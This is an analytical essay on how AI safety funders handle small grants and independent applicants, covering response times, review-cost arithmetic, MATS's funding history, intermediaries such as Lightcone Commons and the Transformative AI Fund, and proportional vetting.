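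## What happens to independent researchers, new groups and small projects?

Funders' records reveal little about the people who don't get grants. Some of them describe their experience online, but nobody seems to have published a representative survey of AI safety applicants from 2025 or 2026. Most of the evidence is therefore anecdotal, and applicants with a grievance probably have more reason to write than those who got a quick answer.

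### Slow answers and silence

The best figures on waiting times come from the LTFF. Its median response time was 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, but the mean over the fund's lifetime was 54 days, so some applicants waited far longer. The fund's chair at the time blamed the delays largely on its reliance on part-time managers, who faced about four times as many applications as in 2020. She changed the application form to warn people that the fund was short of capacity and might miss their deadline.

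EA Funds has also reported more favorable figures. Across all its funds, people who had applied in the previous 90 days waited an average of 25 days for a decision, and applicants who filled in an anonymous feedback form rated the processing time at about 4.6 out of 5. A critic pointed out that the average leaves out applicants still waiting. The feedback scores probably have the same flaw, since applicants who never hear back are unlikely to fill in the form.

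A funder may leave applicants waiting because it is short of money rather than reviewers. A commenter under *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* had applied in April, emailed twice over the next four months and heard nothing. The fund apologized for missing the emails, but it had also put roughly the bottom 40% of the grants above its bar on hold because it didn't know how much money it would have. AI Safety Support, a small group that helped people enter the field, ran out of money while waiting for the same fund. Its head learned only afterward that the fund had been short of money too.

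On an open platform, an applicant may get no answer because nobody with a budget looks at the proposal. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*, by someone who has helped projects raise about $2 million, makes this complaint about Manifund. A Manifund staff member replied that its regrantors were less active than he would like and that they make many of their grants in the last months of the year. Someone who posts a project in March might therefore wait until December, with no way of knowing to expect the delay.

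Waiting is harder on an applicant with no reserves. *We're building grantmaking.ai* complains that outsiders can't tell whether a project already has all the money it needs or needs $30,000 to survive another quarter. It also describes grantees applying to five funders whose forms differ slightly. If each application took the 20 hours that Coefficient typically asks of applicants, the five would take 100 hours. The smaller funders' forms are presumably shorter, but every application takes some minimum amount of time, which is much easier to justify for $5 million than for $30,000.

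### Refusals that reveal little about merit

Astral Codex Ten's grants program, which isn't limited to AI safety, has refused good proposals for lack of time, as Hazell said Coefficient does. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the program funded 42 of 654 applications. The program turned down some good ideas because the evaluators couldn't look into them deeply enough to feel comfortable, and others because of conflicts of interest or lack of money. It didn't give a number for each reason, so lack of time may explain many of the 612 refusals or only a few.

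In a 2026 update, Coefficient Giving announced faster decisions but said it still expected to refuse many proposals, "even good ones," to concentrate on its most important bets.

An applicant who is rejected without a reason has to guess why. She may give up on a good project that nobody had time to read properly, or spend another year on a bad one because she blames the reviewers' workload for the rejection. *David Kristoffersson's Quick takes* accepts that AI safety funders can't give everyone individual feedback and asks them to share statistics instead.

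*What I Learned About EA Funding by Trying to Get Some* (2026) describes how even a little information can help a rejected applicant. The Mozilla Foundation, which had more than 1,000 applicants for 10 places, sent a rejection email that gave the acceptance rate and described what the strongest applications had in common. The applicant used this to improve an application to SFF. The account also concludes that the rejection was "about math, not merit." That goes too far, because a project rejected at a 1% acceptance rate could be excellent or terrible, but the low rate is a reason not to treat one refusal as a verdict on the project.

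Apart Research, an AI safety group that had expanded quickly, decided to spend more time in San Francisco and London after its funding fell short of its expectations in 2025, so that it could answer funders' doubts in person. It usually heard about those doubts only after the grant process had ended, and felt that it often had fairly good answers, though any group in its position would naturally think so. Still, if reviewers have no time for a second conversation, an applicant who meets them socially has an advantage over one who lives in Nairobi or Warsaw.

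### What applicants do instead

*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* warns that applicants who can't get money in time may choose a PhD or a secure job where they might do less good. The post was a fundraising appeal for small, fast grants, and it doesn't say how often this happens. A PhD can also be good preparation for AI safety research, so not everyone who makes this choice is a loss to the field.

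*Stop Applying And Get To Work* recommends starting useful work without waiting for anyone's approval, provided that you can motivate yourself and have enough of a financial safety net. Its author began moving into AI safety in March 2025, spent about seven months applying mainly for jobs and fellowships, and gave up on applications after finding them discouraging. These were not grant applications, but an independent researcher without a grant also has to choose between applying again and starting work unfunded. If many people followed the advice, those who kept working independently would be people with savings or family money, who aren't necessarily the ones with the best ideas.

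A partial grant may not help applicants who need the full amount. Someone who needs $30,000 to leave a job and do six months of research can't leave for $5,000, so the smaller grant may produce only a few weekends of work.

Applicants can also respond by asking for more money, because a larger request can clear the hurdle that stops small grants. With the earlier assumptions (20 hours of review at $12,500 an hour), a grant has to do at least $250,000 more good than keeping the money. A $50,000 project with a return of 4 does only $150,000 more, so it fails. If the applicant adds $200,000 of further work with a return of 1.5, that work adds the other $100,000 and the request just passes. No AI safety applicant seems to have described padding a budget in 2025 or 2026, though few people would admit to it.

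The funder should be happy with that larger request, because the added work is better than keeping the money. The applicant may be less happy, since a researcher who wanted six quiet months now has to hire and manage people. If the added work returns less than 1, it makes the request worse, and padding can succeed only if the reviewer misses it. Busy reviewers may well do so, but a padded budget also gives them more to question.

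McAleese also suggested in 2023 that independent researchers join or form an organization to become easier to fund, since this would reduce grantmakers' administrative work and give the researchers more credibility. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* says that SFF's application is demanding in ways that make sense for an organization but not for one person, and that SFF's evaluators have trouble assessing dozens of extra proposals that need a lot of technical reading. Someone familiar with the process replied that individuals can still succeed, and that about four had in a recent round.

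Coefficient's preference for applicants backed by an institution creates the same incentive, as do the tax rules on grants to individuals. It is hard to tell how many people act on it, because someone who joins a research group gets a salary, colleagues and a desk as well as better access to funders, and may not know which of these mattered most.

### What a small first grant can buy

A funder that turns away small projects can also lose future large grantees. The usual example is MATS, which grew out of a student project that Coefficient Giving funded with $250,000 in 2019. MATS grew from five fellows in its first cohort to about 100 per cohort, and now has a few dozen full-time staff.

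The 2019 grant probably didn't pay for the five fellows, though. Open Philanthropy later made three grants totaling $195,000 for a two-month MATS program, following an earlier grant in May 2021. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* then describes a further $1,008,127 for the second cohort. The two pages together suggest this sequence:

| Approximate date | Amount | Purpose |
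|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $250,000 | A student project that grew into MATS |
| November 2021 | $195,000 | The first cohort |
| 2022 | $1,008,127 | The second cohort |
| May 2025 | $23.6 million over two years | General support |

The last figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research*, which copies the funder's description but marks the entry as failing a source check. Two separate Open Philanthropy grants, totaling $2.3 million, supported research by the winter 2024–25 cohort.

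The $195,000 initially paid to train five people, at $39,000 each. If MATS runs two cohorts of 100 a year, the 2025 grant comes to about $59,000 per fellow, without counting money from other funders. The program may offer each fellow more now, but training clearly hasn't become cheaper. Most of the early grants' value came from helping to create an organization that could train hundreds of people, which a reviewer who counted only the first five would have missed.

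MATS reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, but it admits only 4–7% of applicants, so many alumni might have entered the field without it. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive and the source of this story, discloses that his wife joined MATS in December 2025. ARM Fund's *Viktor Warlop, Oliver Zhang* records that a fund specializing in small grants also backed the second cohort, so MATS might have found enough money to continue even if Coefficient had refused.

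A small grant also gives the funder information. Suppose a funder meets 20 new groups. With $20 million each, one group would have a return of 1.5 and the other 19 would have a return of only 0.5, but nobody can tell in advance which group is the good one. Giving $20 million to each of them would be a bad idea, because the average return would be 0.55.

The funder could instead give each group $250,000 and see how it performs. Suppose these first grants return 0.8 on average, so the funder loses $1 million of value on the $5 million it spends. It then gives $20 million to the group that did well, and gains $10 million compared with keeping the money. Twenty reviews of 20 hours each, at $12,500 an hour, cost another $5 million, which leaves a gain of $4 million. Making the small grants was therefore the right decision, even though all 20 would have failed a test that counted only their immediate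 output.

With these numbers, the plan breaks even if one group in 33 succeeds. Berger writes that new grantees take far more labor per dollar at first, though they can produce greater benefits later. If each new group needed 100 hours of staff time, the plan would lose $16 million, and about one group in eight would have to succeed for it to break even. So the value of information justifies many small grants that take little time to review, but only a few that need a lot of help.

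The calculation also assumes that the first grant reveals which group is good, which may not be true in AI safety. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* points out that the field's most important result is whether advanced AI turns out well, and that funders can't wait for that before deciding on a renewal. A first MATS cohort could show that the students were able to run a program and that good mentors would take part, but not how much the training reduced the risk from AI. Funders therefore learn more from small grants about people's competence than about whether their plan is right.

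### How many small grants lead nowhere?

Since MATS is a hand-picked success, the useful number is how many comparable grants a funder had to make to get one MATS.

The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the LTFF, expects most of its grants to yield little or nothing and hopes that an occasional great success will make up for the rest. Looking back in 2023, the LTFF's chair named seven publicly reported grantees whose grants she thought had been great, including MATS and three individuals. The LTFF had made 263 grants in the previous year alone.

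Judging the LTFF by how many of its 820 or more grants produced an organization the size of MATS would be too harsh. If MATS were the only one, the success rate would be far below one in 33, but many of those grants paid for a few months of study or research and were not meant to start an organization. Recent grantees have also had little time to grow, and the fund kept some grants private. The LTFF's managers also gave up less to review grants than the reviewers in the example, because they weren't passing up multimillion-dollar grants to do it.

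A fairer test would follow every grant a fund made in one round for several years. The Long-Term Future Fund made 21 grants in its April 2019 round, the same year as Coefficient's $250,000 grant. The write-up gives the managers' reasons for choosing each grantee, but it was published with the grants, before there were any results.

Following up all 21 of those grants wouldn't be enough to estimate how often small grants lead to an organization like MATS. If one in 33 does, a round of 21 still has about an even chance of producing none. Someone would have to follow several hundred grants to estimate such a low rate, including those whose grantees are now hard to trace. Until someone does, we know from MATS that a small grant can be enormously valuable, but we don't know whether the average one is.

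### The case against funding independents

Some independent researchers would do better inside an organization. A person working alone on a six-month grant may have nobody to point out an early mistake. The second MATS cohort, by contrast, had mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Supervision also helps the funder, because a good mentor will notice a failing project long before the final report.

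People who once needed an individual grant now have other options. Parikh noted in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that other grantmakers had set up programs making many grants for technical work, policy and career changes. Two MATS cohorts a year would support about 200 people, not far below the 263 grants the LTFF made in 2022–23.

But fellowships don't replace everything the LTFF did. The LTFF funded about 30% of its applications that year, while MATS admits 4–7%, although the two groups of applicants may differ a lot. Fellowships also last for a fixed period and require a mentor who wants to supervise the work, so they suit a talented beginner with flexible interests much better than a researcher in her forties with an unusual idea that doesn't interest any mentor.

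Some small projects are also weak, and funders are right to refuse those quickly. In a 2026 discussion of a new round of $5,000 to $50,000 grants, one participant had the impression that money was plentiful and great applicants were scarce. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* says instead that many of the opportunities with the highest impact per dollar are small. Neither offers data. They could both be right, since the best small projects may be outstanding even if most are poor, but then someone has to take the time to tell them apart.

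That is especially hard for theoretical research. A reviewer can often judge an experimental project partly by its code and early results, but may need deep expertise to tell an original theory from a confused one. The same review criticizes Open Philanthropy for relying on credentials in such cases and asks it to hire some of the very rare people who can judge the ideas. If those people are as rare as the review claims, relying on credentials may be a sensible use of a generalist's time, even if it is unfair to outsiders.

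### What science funders have learned about grant size

Science funders have much more data than AI safety funders on whether to make many small grants or a few large ones. In *Big Science vs. Little Science*, Fortin and Currie (2013) studied university researchers in three disciplines who had grants from Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council. They compared each researcher's funding with four measures of impact over four years: articles published, citations to those articles, citations to the most cited article, and the number of highly cited articles.

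Researchers with more funding had more impact, but the relationship was weak, and larger grants generally produced less impact per dollar. Researchers who also received money from Canada's health research agency were no more productive than those who didn't, and researchers whose funding increased didn't predictably have more impact afterward.

The grants Fortin and Currie studied weren't assigned at random. But better researchers probably attract larger grants, which should make large grants look more effective than they are. This makes the weak relationship they found more striking.

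Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2020) reviewed the wider literature in *Concentration or Dispersal of Research Funding?* They screened 3,567 articles and examined 92 closely. Most of the arguments they found favored spreading money more widely, and many empirical studies found that performance rose no faster than grant size.

These results should make AI safety funders wary of assuming that a larger grant buys better research per dollar. But they apply only partly to independent researchers. A Canadian professor usually already has a university salary, an office and students, so a small grant adds to a working laboratory. An independent AI safety researcher may need the grant to pay the rent. In that case, the first $10,000 can be almost useless until another $30,000 makes the work possible. Research that depends on expensive computing may have a similar threshold.

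The professors had also passed years of selection, so their results are weak evidence about unknown applicants with no track record. Citations are a poor measure of a policy group's work, or of safety research that an AI company uses without publishing anything.

The largest difference is review time. Fortin and Currie measured impact per dollar of grant money and didn't count the cost of choosing grantees. If review took little time, a 50% higher impact per dollar from small grants would be a good reason to spread money widely. But in the earlier example, a $50,000 grant needs almost six times the return of a $5 million grant to justify the same 20 hours of review, so a 50% advantage would be far too small.

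## How far do intermediaries and pooled funds solve the problem?

A 50% advantage might be enough if the large funder didn't have to review the small grants itself. It can avoid this by funding an intermediary, an organization that divides one large grant into many smaller grants, stipends or salaries. The intermediary's staff read the applications, and the funder judges only whether they choose well.

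### What the large funder saves

Suppose a funder wants to give 100 people $50,000 each. At 20 hours per grant, its staff would need 2,000 hours to review them. At $12,500 an hour, as in the earlier example, the reviews would displace $25 million worth of good, so the hurdle formula gives a required return of 6.0.

The funder could instead spend 60 hours reviewing an intermediary and give it the whole $5 million. Those 60 hours cost $750,000. If the intermediary keeps a 5% fee, it can pass on $4.75 million, enough for 95 of the 100 grants. To justify the combined $5.75 million, those grants need an average return of about $1.21 per dollar ($5.75 million divided by $4.75 million).

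The 60 hours, the 5%, and the 1,000 hours that the intermediary spends on its own reviews (a little over ten per grant) are all assumptions. The 1.21 includes those 1,000 hours only through the $250,000 fee, which would pay for them at $250 an hour. But the intermediary's reviewers may have other valuable work to do, and the funder may not trust them completely. The table shows how the required return changes.

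| Who reviews the small grants | Funder's hours | Value of an intermediary's hour | Return needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The funder | 2,000 | none used | 6.0 |
| An intermediary | 60 | covered by the fee | 1.21 |
| An intermediary whose staff could be making other small grants | 60 | $1,750 | 1.58 |
| An intermediary whose staff could be working for the large funder | 60 | $12,500 | 3.84 |
| An intermediary, with the funder rechecking each grant for 5 hours | 535 | covered by the fee | 2.46 |

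The $1,750 comes from the earlier example of a fund that makes only small grants. With $12,500 for the intermediary's staff, most of the original problem remains, and the required return is below 6.0 only because the intermediary works twice as fast. An intermediary therefore helps most if it finds reviewers the large funder couldn't or wouldn't hire, such as researchers who can spare one day a week.

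Small or new intermediaries face much the same hurdles as small or new grantees. If the funder spent 60 hours on an intermediary that wanted only $500,000, its grants would need an average return of 2.63. A new intermediary also takes longer to check than a familiar one, so a busy funder will probably prefer to renew a few large intermediaries.

Few extra reviewers are needed. At ten hours per grant, eight or nine people who each spend 1,200 hours a year on reviews could give out $50 million a year in $50,000 grants. That sum is about 5% of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety in 2026. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, whose figures are partly guesses, Manifund and the training organization BlueDot Impact together expected to give out only about $10 million.

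### Funds, fellowships and hosts

A fund for small grants is the most direct kind of intermediary. BlueDot started making small grants in 2026, mostly to individuals and new projects. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund pools money from several donors to fill urgent gaps, and has raised about $30 million in three years.

These funds also give through one another. Coefficient gives money to BlueDot, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some grants through Manifund. If two intermediaries in a row each kept 5%, the $5 million in the example would shrink to $4.51 million and the required return would rise from 1.21 to 1.27. A second fee raises the required return much less than a second review, which raised it to 2.46.

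Fellowships let a funder support several people through one grant. The Generator Residency in Berkeley, for example, will pay AI safety generalists $8,500 a month for three months in early 2027, according to New_ Public's *Bulletin Board*. To support 20 such people, a funder could review one request for $510,000 in stipends instead of 20 requests for $25,500 each. The program's staff choose the fellows and can see how they are doing. But fellows have to fit the program's dates and purpose, which an individual grant wouldn't require.

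A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that receives money for a project that lacks charitable status and takes legal responsibility for how the project spends it. This can get around most of the legal limits on grants to individuals. A sponsor saves the funder paperwork, but the funder still has to do most of the judging of whether the project is good. A host organization that employs a researcher can do more, because it also supervises the work.

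### Pooled review

Several funders can also share one review. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project with money from partners including OpenAI and Microsoft. In its first round, the project received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 for a full application and announced 60 grantees. If the partners had run separate programs, many researchers would have applied to several of them, and several teams would have read the same ideas.

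Sharing a review doesn't necessarily help small applicants, however. The Alignment Project has £27 million, which would average £450,000 per grantee if it all went to the first 60. It may keep some of the money for later rounds, but it doesn't seem to be designed mainly for people who need $40,000.

A pooled fund also depends on whoever runs it. Four AI companies and several philanthropic donors put more than $10 million into the AI Safety Fund, which the Meridian Institute managed at first. In June 2025 the institute announced that it was winding down, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund has since made further grants, but the donors' original review of the institute became much less useful.

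### Donor lotteries

A donor lottery saves small donors research time. Suppose 100 people each put in $5,000, and one of them, chosen at random, decides where all $500,000 goes. Each donor still directs $5,000 on average, but only the winner has to do research. If people put in different amounts, their chances of winning are proportional to their contributions.

If choosing well takes 40 hours, a lottery cuts the 100 donors' combined research time from 4,000 hours to 40. A donor who values her time at $50 an hour would otherwise spend $2,000 worth of it on a $5,000 gift. In the lottery, she spends an average of 24 minutes, worth $20.

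If 100 people each put $5,000 into a donor lottery, the winner can justify the time to investigate small projects that nobody would investigate for a $5,000 gift. But reviewing ten grants of $50,000 would take the winner 200 hours at 20 hours each, and giving the whole $500,000 to one well-known organization would take far less. The lottery stops 100 people from repeating the same research, but it doesn't make a small grant any quicker to review.

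### The Long-Term Future Fund loses its managers

The LTFF was the best-known intermediary for small AI safety grants, and had made more than 820 of them since 2017, until its managers decided to close it in 2026. They left partly because they thought they could do more good with other work, and Coefficient's reviewers face the same problem with small grants. One of the LTFF's managers, Oliver Habryka, was starting Lightcone Commons.

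Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, could have given its name to a new team. He decided against it because he thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people, and he wanted donors to judge the new team on its own grants. This was honest, but it points to a problem for anyone who relies on intermediaries. A large funder saves time by reviewing an intermediary once and trusting it for years, but it has to review the intermediary again when the people it reviewed leave.

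The managers kept control of up to three-quarters of the remaining money, about $2 million, and planned to spend it mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. The rest, about $1 million, went to start the Transformative AI Fund, a new fund for small grants at EA Funds. The LTFF also moved almost all its open applications to Lightcone Commons, with the applicants' permission, so that they didn't have to start again.

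### How the S-Process divides the money

Lightcone Commons uses the S-Process, a method that SFF developed for Jaan Tallinn's giving. Several funders share one pool of applications and evaluators. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, says that SFF and Lightspeed Grants have used it to distribute over $100 million. On the new platform, it works like this:

1. Applicants answer four questions about their work, how they would use the money, the people involved and the logistics. They can keep editing their answers after they apply. Evaluators can also recommend people who never applied.
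2. Platform staff read each application when it arrives, rate it from one to five stars and tag it by subject.
3. Evaluators rank the projects by how much good the next dollar would do at each one. An evaluator might put a researcher's first $40,000 at the top of the list and her next $40,000 near the bottom.
4. Evaluators explain their rankings, argue with one another and revise. At SFF, they vote on which applications to discuss.
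5. Funders rank the evaluators in the same way, which determines how much money follows each evaluator's list. They can also rank projects themselves.
6. The software works out the grants. All the participants take turns giving to whatever they still value most. If several want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets.
7. Funders see the result and can change their minds. Once they all approve, they have two months to pay. Anyone who doesn't pay can't take part again.

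Suppose one funder has $4 million, another has $1 million, and both want a researcher to have $50,000. The first pays $40,000 and the second pays $10,000. If the second funder thinks she should have $80,000, it pays the extra $30,000 alone.

This rule is meant to stop funders from waiting for each other. According to the Lightcone Commons website, each donor to a nonprofit would like to go last, because if others pay first, the donor has more left for things nobody else will fund. A funder could still pretend not to care about a popular project. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Zvi, 2026) says people can game the system somewhat, but not without making it obvious. Zvi, a blogger who has evaluated grants for SFF four times, was about to become an evaluator on the new platform, so he had a stake in its success.

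The S-Process has no minimum grant and no built-in preference for large ones, because it ranks projects by the value of the next dollar. It also takes little of a funder's time. Habryka estimates that funders who bring their own evaluator need only two or three hours plus an introductory call. Those who choose among unfamiliar evaluators need about 10 hours, and those who want to pick projects themselves need about 50.

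### The evaluators run short of time too

Most of the work moves to the evaluators. Habryka expects each one to spend at least 40 to 50 hours getting started, plus 20 to 30 hours per round. Seven people had agreed to evaluate the first round, which would take them at least 420 to 560 hours in total. The eight funders on Habryka's tentative list would need another 80 hours to choose among the evaluators. Picking projects themselves would have taken those funders only about 400 hours.

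So the first round may not have saved any time overall. The evaluators should need only 140 to 210 hours for each later round, and the savings grow as more funders join. Even in the first round, people who know the field did the work instead of busy donors who may know little about it. The improvement in quality may matter more to a new donor than the time saved.

SFF's experience suggests that evaluators can become overloaded. In SFF's 2026 round, Zvi and his fellow evaluators faced more than 200 applications, even after a first filter removed those without an initial endorsement. Each evaluator was supposed to spend 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application. Zvi has consistently spent more than the expected hours, sometimes several times more, and still felt "starved for time." He thought the process was clearly breaking down under the number of applications.

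Zvi also complained that SFF's procedures made evaluators go back to every application several times without much benefit. Some of the shortage therefore came from how SFF organized the work. Better software was already saving time by the end of the round, and he thought many easy improvements remained.

A shortage of review time affects a round like this differently than it affects Coefficient. The round's funders have already decided roughly how much to give, so an extra hour of review mostly improves the choice of grants and doesn't increase the total given. Zvi says he could happily have recommended vastly more money than SFF had. As in the earlier case of scarce money, the size of a grant matters little, so small applicants should do better, provided somebody reads their applications carefully.

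Lightcone Commons tries to reduce the workload by letting evaluators ignore applications outside their specialties, as Zvi plans to do. This should improve reviews of the applications they do read, but an unusual project could fall outside everyone's specialty and might then be read only by the staff who give the initial star ratings. A commenter on the announcement asked how much those staff would steer the money according to their own criteria, which is a fair question because a low rating could put off a busy evaluator.

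The way the platform pays evaluators may also favor large grants. With the 2% fee, an evaluator who has $1 million to allocate earns $20,000 whether she recommends one large grant or twenty grants of $50,000, and the twenty take much more work. Funders can counter this by trusting evaluators who cover more applications, but a funder who spends only 10 hours on the whole process may not notice what an evaluator left out.

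### How long applicants wait

The first round closed on August 23, 2026, and Habryka promised recommendations by about October 23. Anyone who applied a day late would wait until about January 23, five months after applying. The LTFF's median wait had earlier been 29 days.

When a commenter objected to the delay, Habryka replied that the average delay would be closer to two months after the first round. He hopes to switch to monthly rounds, probably in early 2027, and cut the average to two or three weeks. He may succeed, but the evaluators would have to make decisions every month alongside their other jobs.

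For urgent cases, the platform has direct grantors, who can spend part of a funder's money immediately on their own judgment. Suppose a grantor gives a project $10,000, and the next round awards it $50,000. The first $10,000 of the award goes back into the grantor's budget, and the project receives the rest. A grantor therefore runs out of money unless the projects they pick go on to win awards. *Launching Lightspeed Grants* (Habryka) describes an earlier version of this idea, in which members of an SFF program could use their balances to make faster grants.

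Direct grants may be the platform's most useful feature for small applicants, because one person can decide without waiting for a committee. Habryka aims for most successful applicants to receive at least part of their money within two weeks, but he expected few direct grants in the first round.

The platform also takes over the legal work. It has a nonprofit for charitable grants and a company that signs contracts with other recipients. It also offers fiscal sponsorship to individuals whose work qualifies as charitable. Even so, Habryka has found it almost impossible to send money to Russia or India. An Indian researcher suggested that the company pay him for research services instead of giving him a grant, and Habryka agreed to look into it.

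By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had settled the first round's grants. Habryka had expected the round to give out $15 million to $25 million, but that much could fund twenty grants to groups that SFF already supports or several hundred to newcomers. The number of grants below $150,000, and the share of them that went to people without earlier funding, are better measures of whether the platform can replace the LTFF.

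### A fund with more reviewers than money

The Transformative AI Fund resembles the LTFF more closely. It accepts applications at any time from individuals, new organizations and existing organizations with new ideas. Its grants will typically be below $150,000, and it expects few above $300,000.

The new fund's main change is its full-time staff. Lowe Lundin, who led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs it and was hiring a program officer to spend more than 80% of their time on grants. A full-time team should answer applicants faster than the LTFF's part-time managers could, but the fund may lose some of the insight that Parikh valued in people who mostly do other work.

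With about $1 million to start, the fund could make around 23 grants of the LTFF's average size, just under $43,000. Two people working 1,200 hours a year each could review about 240 such grants at 10 hours apiece, but funding them all would take more than $10 million. The fund therefore has much more review time than it has money to grant. If it gave away only $1 million a year, even two salaries of $100,000 would equal a fifth of its grants. An intermediary with full-time staff has low costs per dollar granted only if it has enough money to distribute.

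A large funder could fix this fairly easily, and the new fund argues that the large funder would benefit. Most organizations that can use millions of dollars began with small grants, so a funder that expects to have far more money in a few years needs more new groups to start now. The fund was raising money when it made this argument, but the argument holds if enough of its grantees go on to build larger organizations.

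The fund has held off on promising a response time until it can meet one. It planned to publish its first quarterly report, with figures on its grants and performance, before the end of 2026. The report doesn't seem to be out yet, so it is too early to tell whether the fund's applicants wait less than the LTFF's did.

### The same donors and the same judges

Intermediaries give applicants more places to apply, but many of them depend on the same donors. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, whose money already supports SFF and Coefficient, planned to provide about $15 million of the roughly $24 million on Habryka's list for the first round of Lightcone Commons. Tallinn's $10 million was conditional on another $10 million from other funders. Without Moskovitz's $5 million, the other funders' listed minimums totaled $9.3 million, so if Moskovitz had withdrawn, the round could have lost Tallinn's money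 too.

Both men would probably lose heavily in an AI crash. Chen asked several people how likely the leading AI companies were to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One quoted an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher. In a crash like that, SFF, Coefficient and Lightcone Commons could all have to cut their grants at the same time, leaving applicants without alternatives.

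The people choosing the grants overlap as well. Habryka lists Parikh as an evaluator for the first round, as managing director of the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and as head of the LTFF. Parikh also advises the Transformative AI Fund. He has more experience with small AI safety grants than almost anyone, so it makes sense that all these funders want his help. But if he finds a researcher's idea unconvincing, he may be the one judging it again when the researcher applies to another fund.

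The preferences of an intermediary's reviewers can unintentionally shape a field. For example, researchers who review grants may find a research plan easier to appreciate than a plan for political advocacy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund set up themed rounds for 2026 partly for kinds of work that its earlier rounds may not have supported. A large funder that gives all its small-grant money to one intermediary won't see the projects that the intermediary's reviewers tend to overlook.

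Zvi fears that new donors will rely on large regranting organizations that are bureaucratic and cautious, and that all make the same mistakes. He wrote this while promoting an alternative, Lightcone Commons, but it does have one real safeguard, which is that nobody can veto a grant. If six evaluators think a project is hopeless and the seventh thinks it is brilliant, the seventh can still fund it with the money that funders have entrusted to her judgment. A committee that averaged the seven scores would probably reject it.

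The platform can also host funds with different priorities. In November 2026, the research nonprofit Ought was sponsoring an Epistemics Fund there. Its applicants also enter the standard round automatically, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*. One application can then reach several groups of reviewers, which saves the applicant time and makes it less likely that one person's opinion decides the outcome.

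## Can a funder make small grants cheaper to review itself?

A large funder could keep reviewing small grants but spend less time on each, instead of paying an intermediary. In May 2026, a commenter named Buhl asked lukeprog why Coefficient wanted more grantmakers when it could lower its standard of rigor. As an outsider, Buhl had the impression that the staff were overstretched because they spent so long forming their own detailed views on each grant. Buhl guessed that Coefficient would point to active grantmaking as the better use of time, but was skeptical of that too. Buhl had done some work for an incubator and thought founding one organization yourself was usually more effective than getting other people to found a couple.

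Hazell replied in late June that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders had already lowered their standard of rigor over the past year. He said this didn't fully answer the question, and stressed that it was a subjective opinion and that he might be missing things.

Less rigorous review doesn't automatically help small applicants. In the earlier example, a reviewer awards $25,000 in grants per hour, an hour of review is worth $12,500, and a $50,000 grant that takes 20 hours to review needs a return of 6.0. If every review took half as long, the reviewer would award $50,000 per hour, and each hour would be worth $25,000. The small grant would take only 10 hours to review, but it would still need a return of 6.0. The required return would fall only if the funder began to run out of money or good large grants. To help small applicants directly, a funder has to shorten small reviews by a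 larger proportion than large ones.

### Matching scrutiny to the sum

Charity Entrepreneurship's *Different Levels of Vetting Based on Grant Size* (2022) suggests that funders spend five times as long vetting a grant that is ten times larger. Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, had recently received two grants, one ten times the size of the other, and the larger one had involved only about 1.5 times as much vetting.

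Making review time fully proportional to grant size would be impractical. If a $5,000 grant deserves an hour, a $50 million grant would deserve almost five years of full-time work. Part of the review cost is fixed, and beyond some point more checking adds little. The table applies the fivefold rule, starting from one hour for $5,000 and again valuing an hour at $12,500.

| Size of grant | Hours of review | Return needed |
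|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1 | 3.5 |
| $50,000 | 5 | 2.25 |
| $500,000 | 25 | 1.63 |
| $5 million | 125 | 1.31 |

The $50,000 grant now needs a return of 2.25 instead of 6.0. But a funder could also follow the rule by keeping its small reviews as they are and adding hundreds of hours to its large ones, which would worsen the shortage of time. Small applicants benefit only if the funder spends less time reviewing their applications.

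### Quick decisions

*Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*, by a part-time manager at the LTFF, argues that most grants don't deserve much of a reviewer's time. The reviewer will fund the clearly good ones and reject the clearly bad ones anyway. Most of the borderline ones are slightly above or below the bar, so a wrong decision does little harm. Long investigations make sense for the few that could be either very good or very harmful, and only if investigating can reveal which.

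There is a strong case for reviewing a grant quickly if the worst possible outcome is wasted money. Suppose a reviewer worries that a $20,000 project will achieve nothing. Finding this out in time would save $20,000, which is worth about 96 minutes of work at $12,500 an hour. A longer check is worthwhile only if it has some other benefit, such as revealing that a project that looked mediocre is excellent.

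Quick reviews can be worthwhile even if they pick noticeably worse grants. Suppose careful 20-hour reviews pick $50,000 grants with an average return of 4, while two-hour reviews pick grants that average only 2.5. Each carefully chosen grant does $150,000 more good than keeping the money, which is less than the $250,000 its review costs. Each quickly chosen grant does $75,000 more good, and its review costs only $25,000. But the quick grants could be a mistake for a funder short of money. If a dollar could do three dollars' worth of good elsewhere, a return of 2.5 would be too low no matter how short the review was.

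Stein-Perlman (2026) makes a similar case in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, a post advising a new grantmaker. He argues that when review time is scarce, a funder that recommends only what it has seriously investigated will miss some great opportunities. Reviewers naturally fear making a bet that later looks foolish, and he wants them to fear turning down something great just as much. He warns that many of his points come from reasoning rather than experience.

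A shorter application form saves time for both applicants and reviewers. EA Grants chose short forms because its grants were small and speculative. According to its *effective altruism grants project update*, the short forms hurt projects that were hard to describe briefly, so the staff asked for more information when they couldn't judge a project from the form. An unusual research idea may need that follow-up more than a familiar kind of project.

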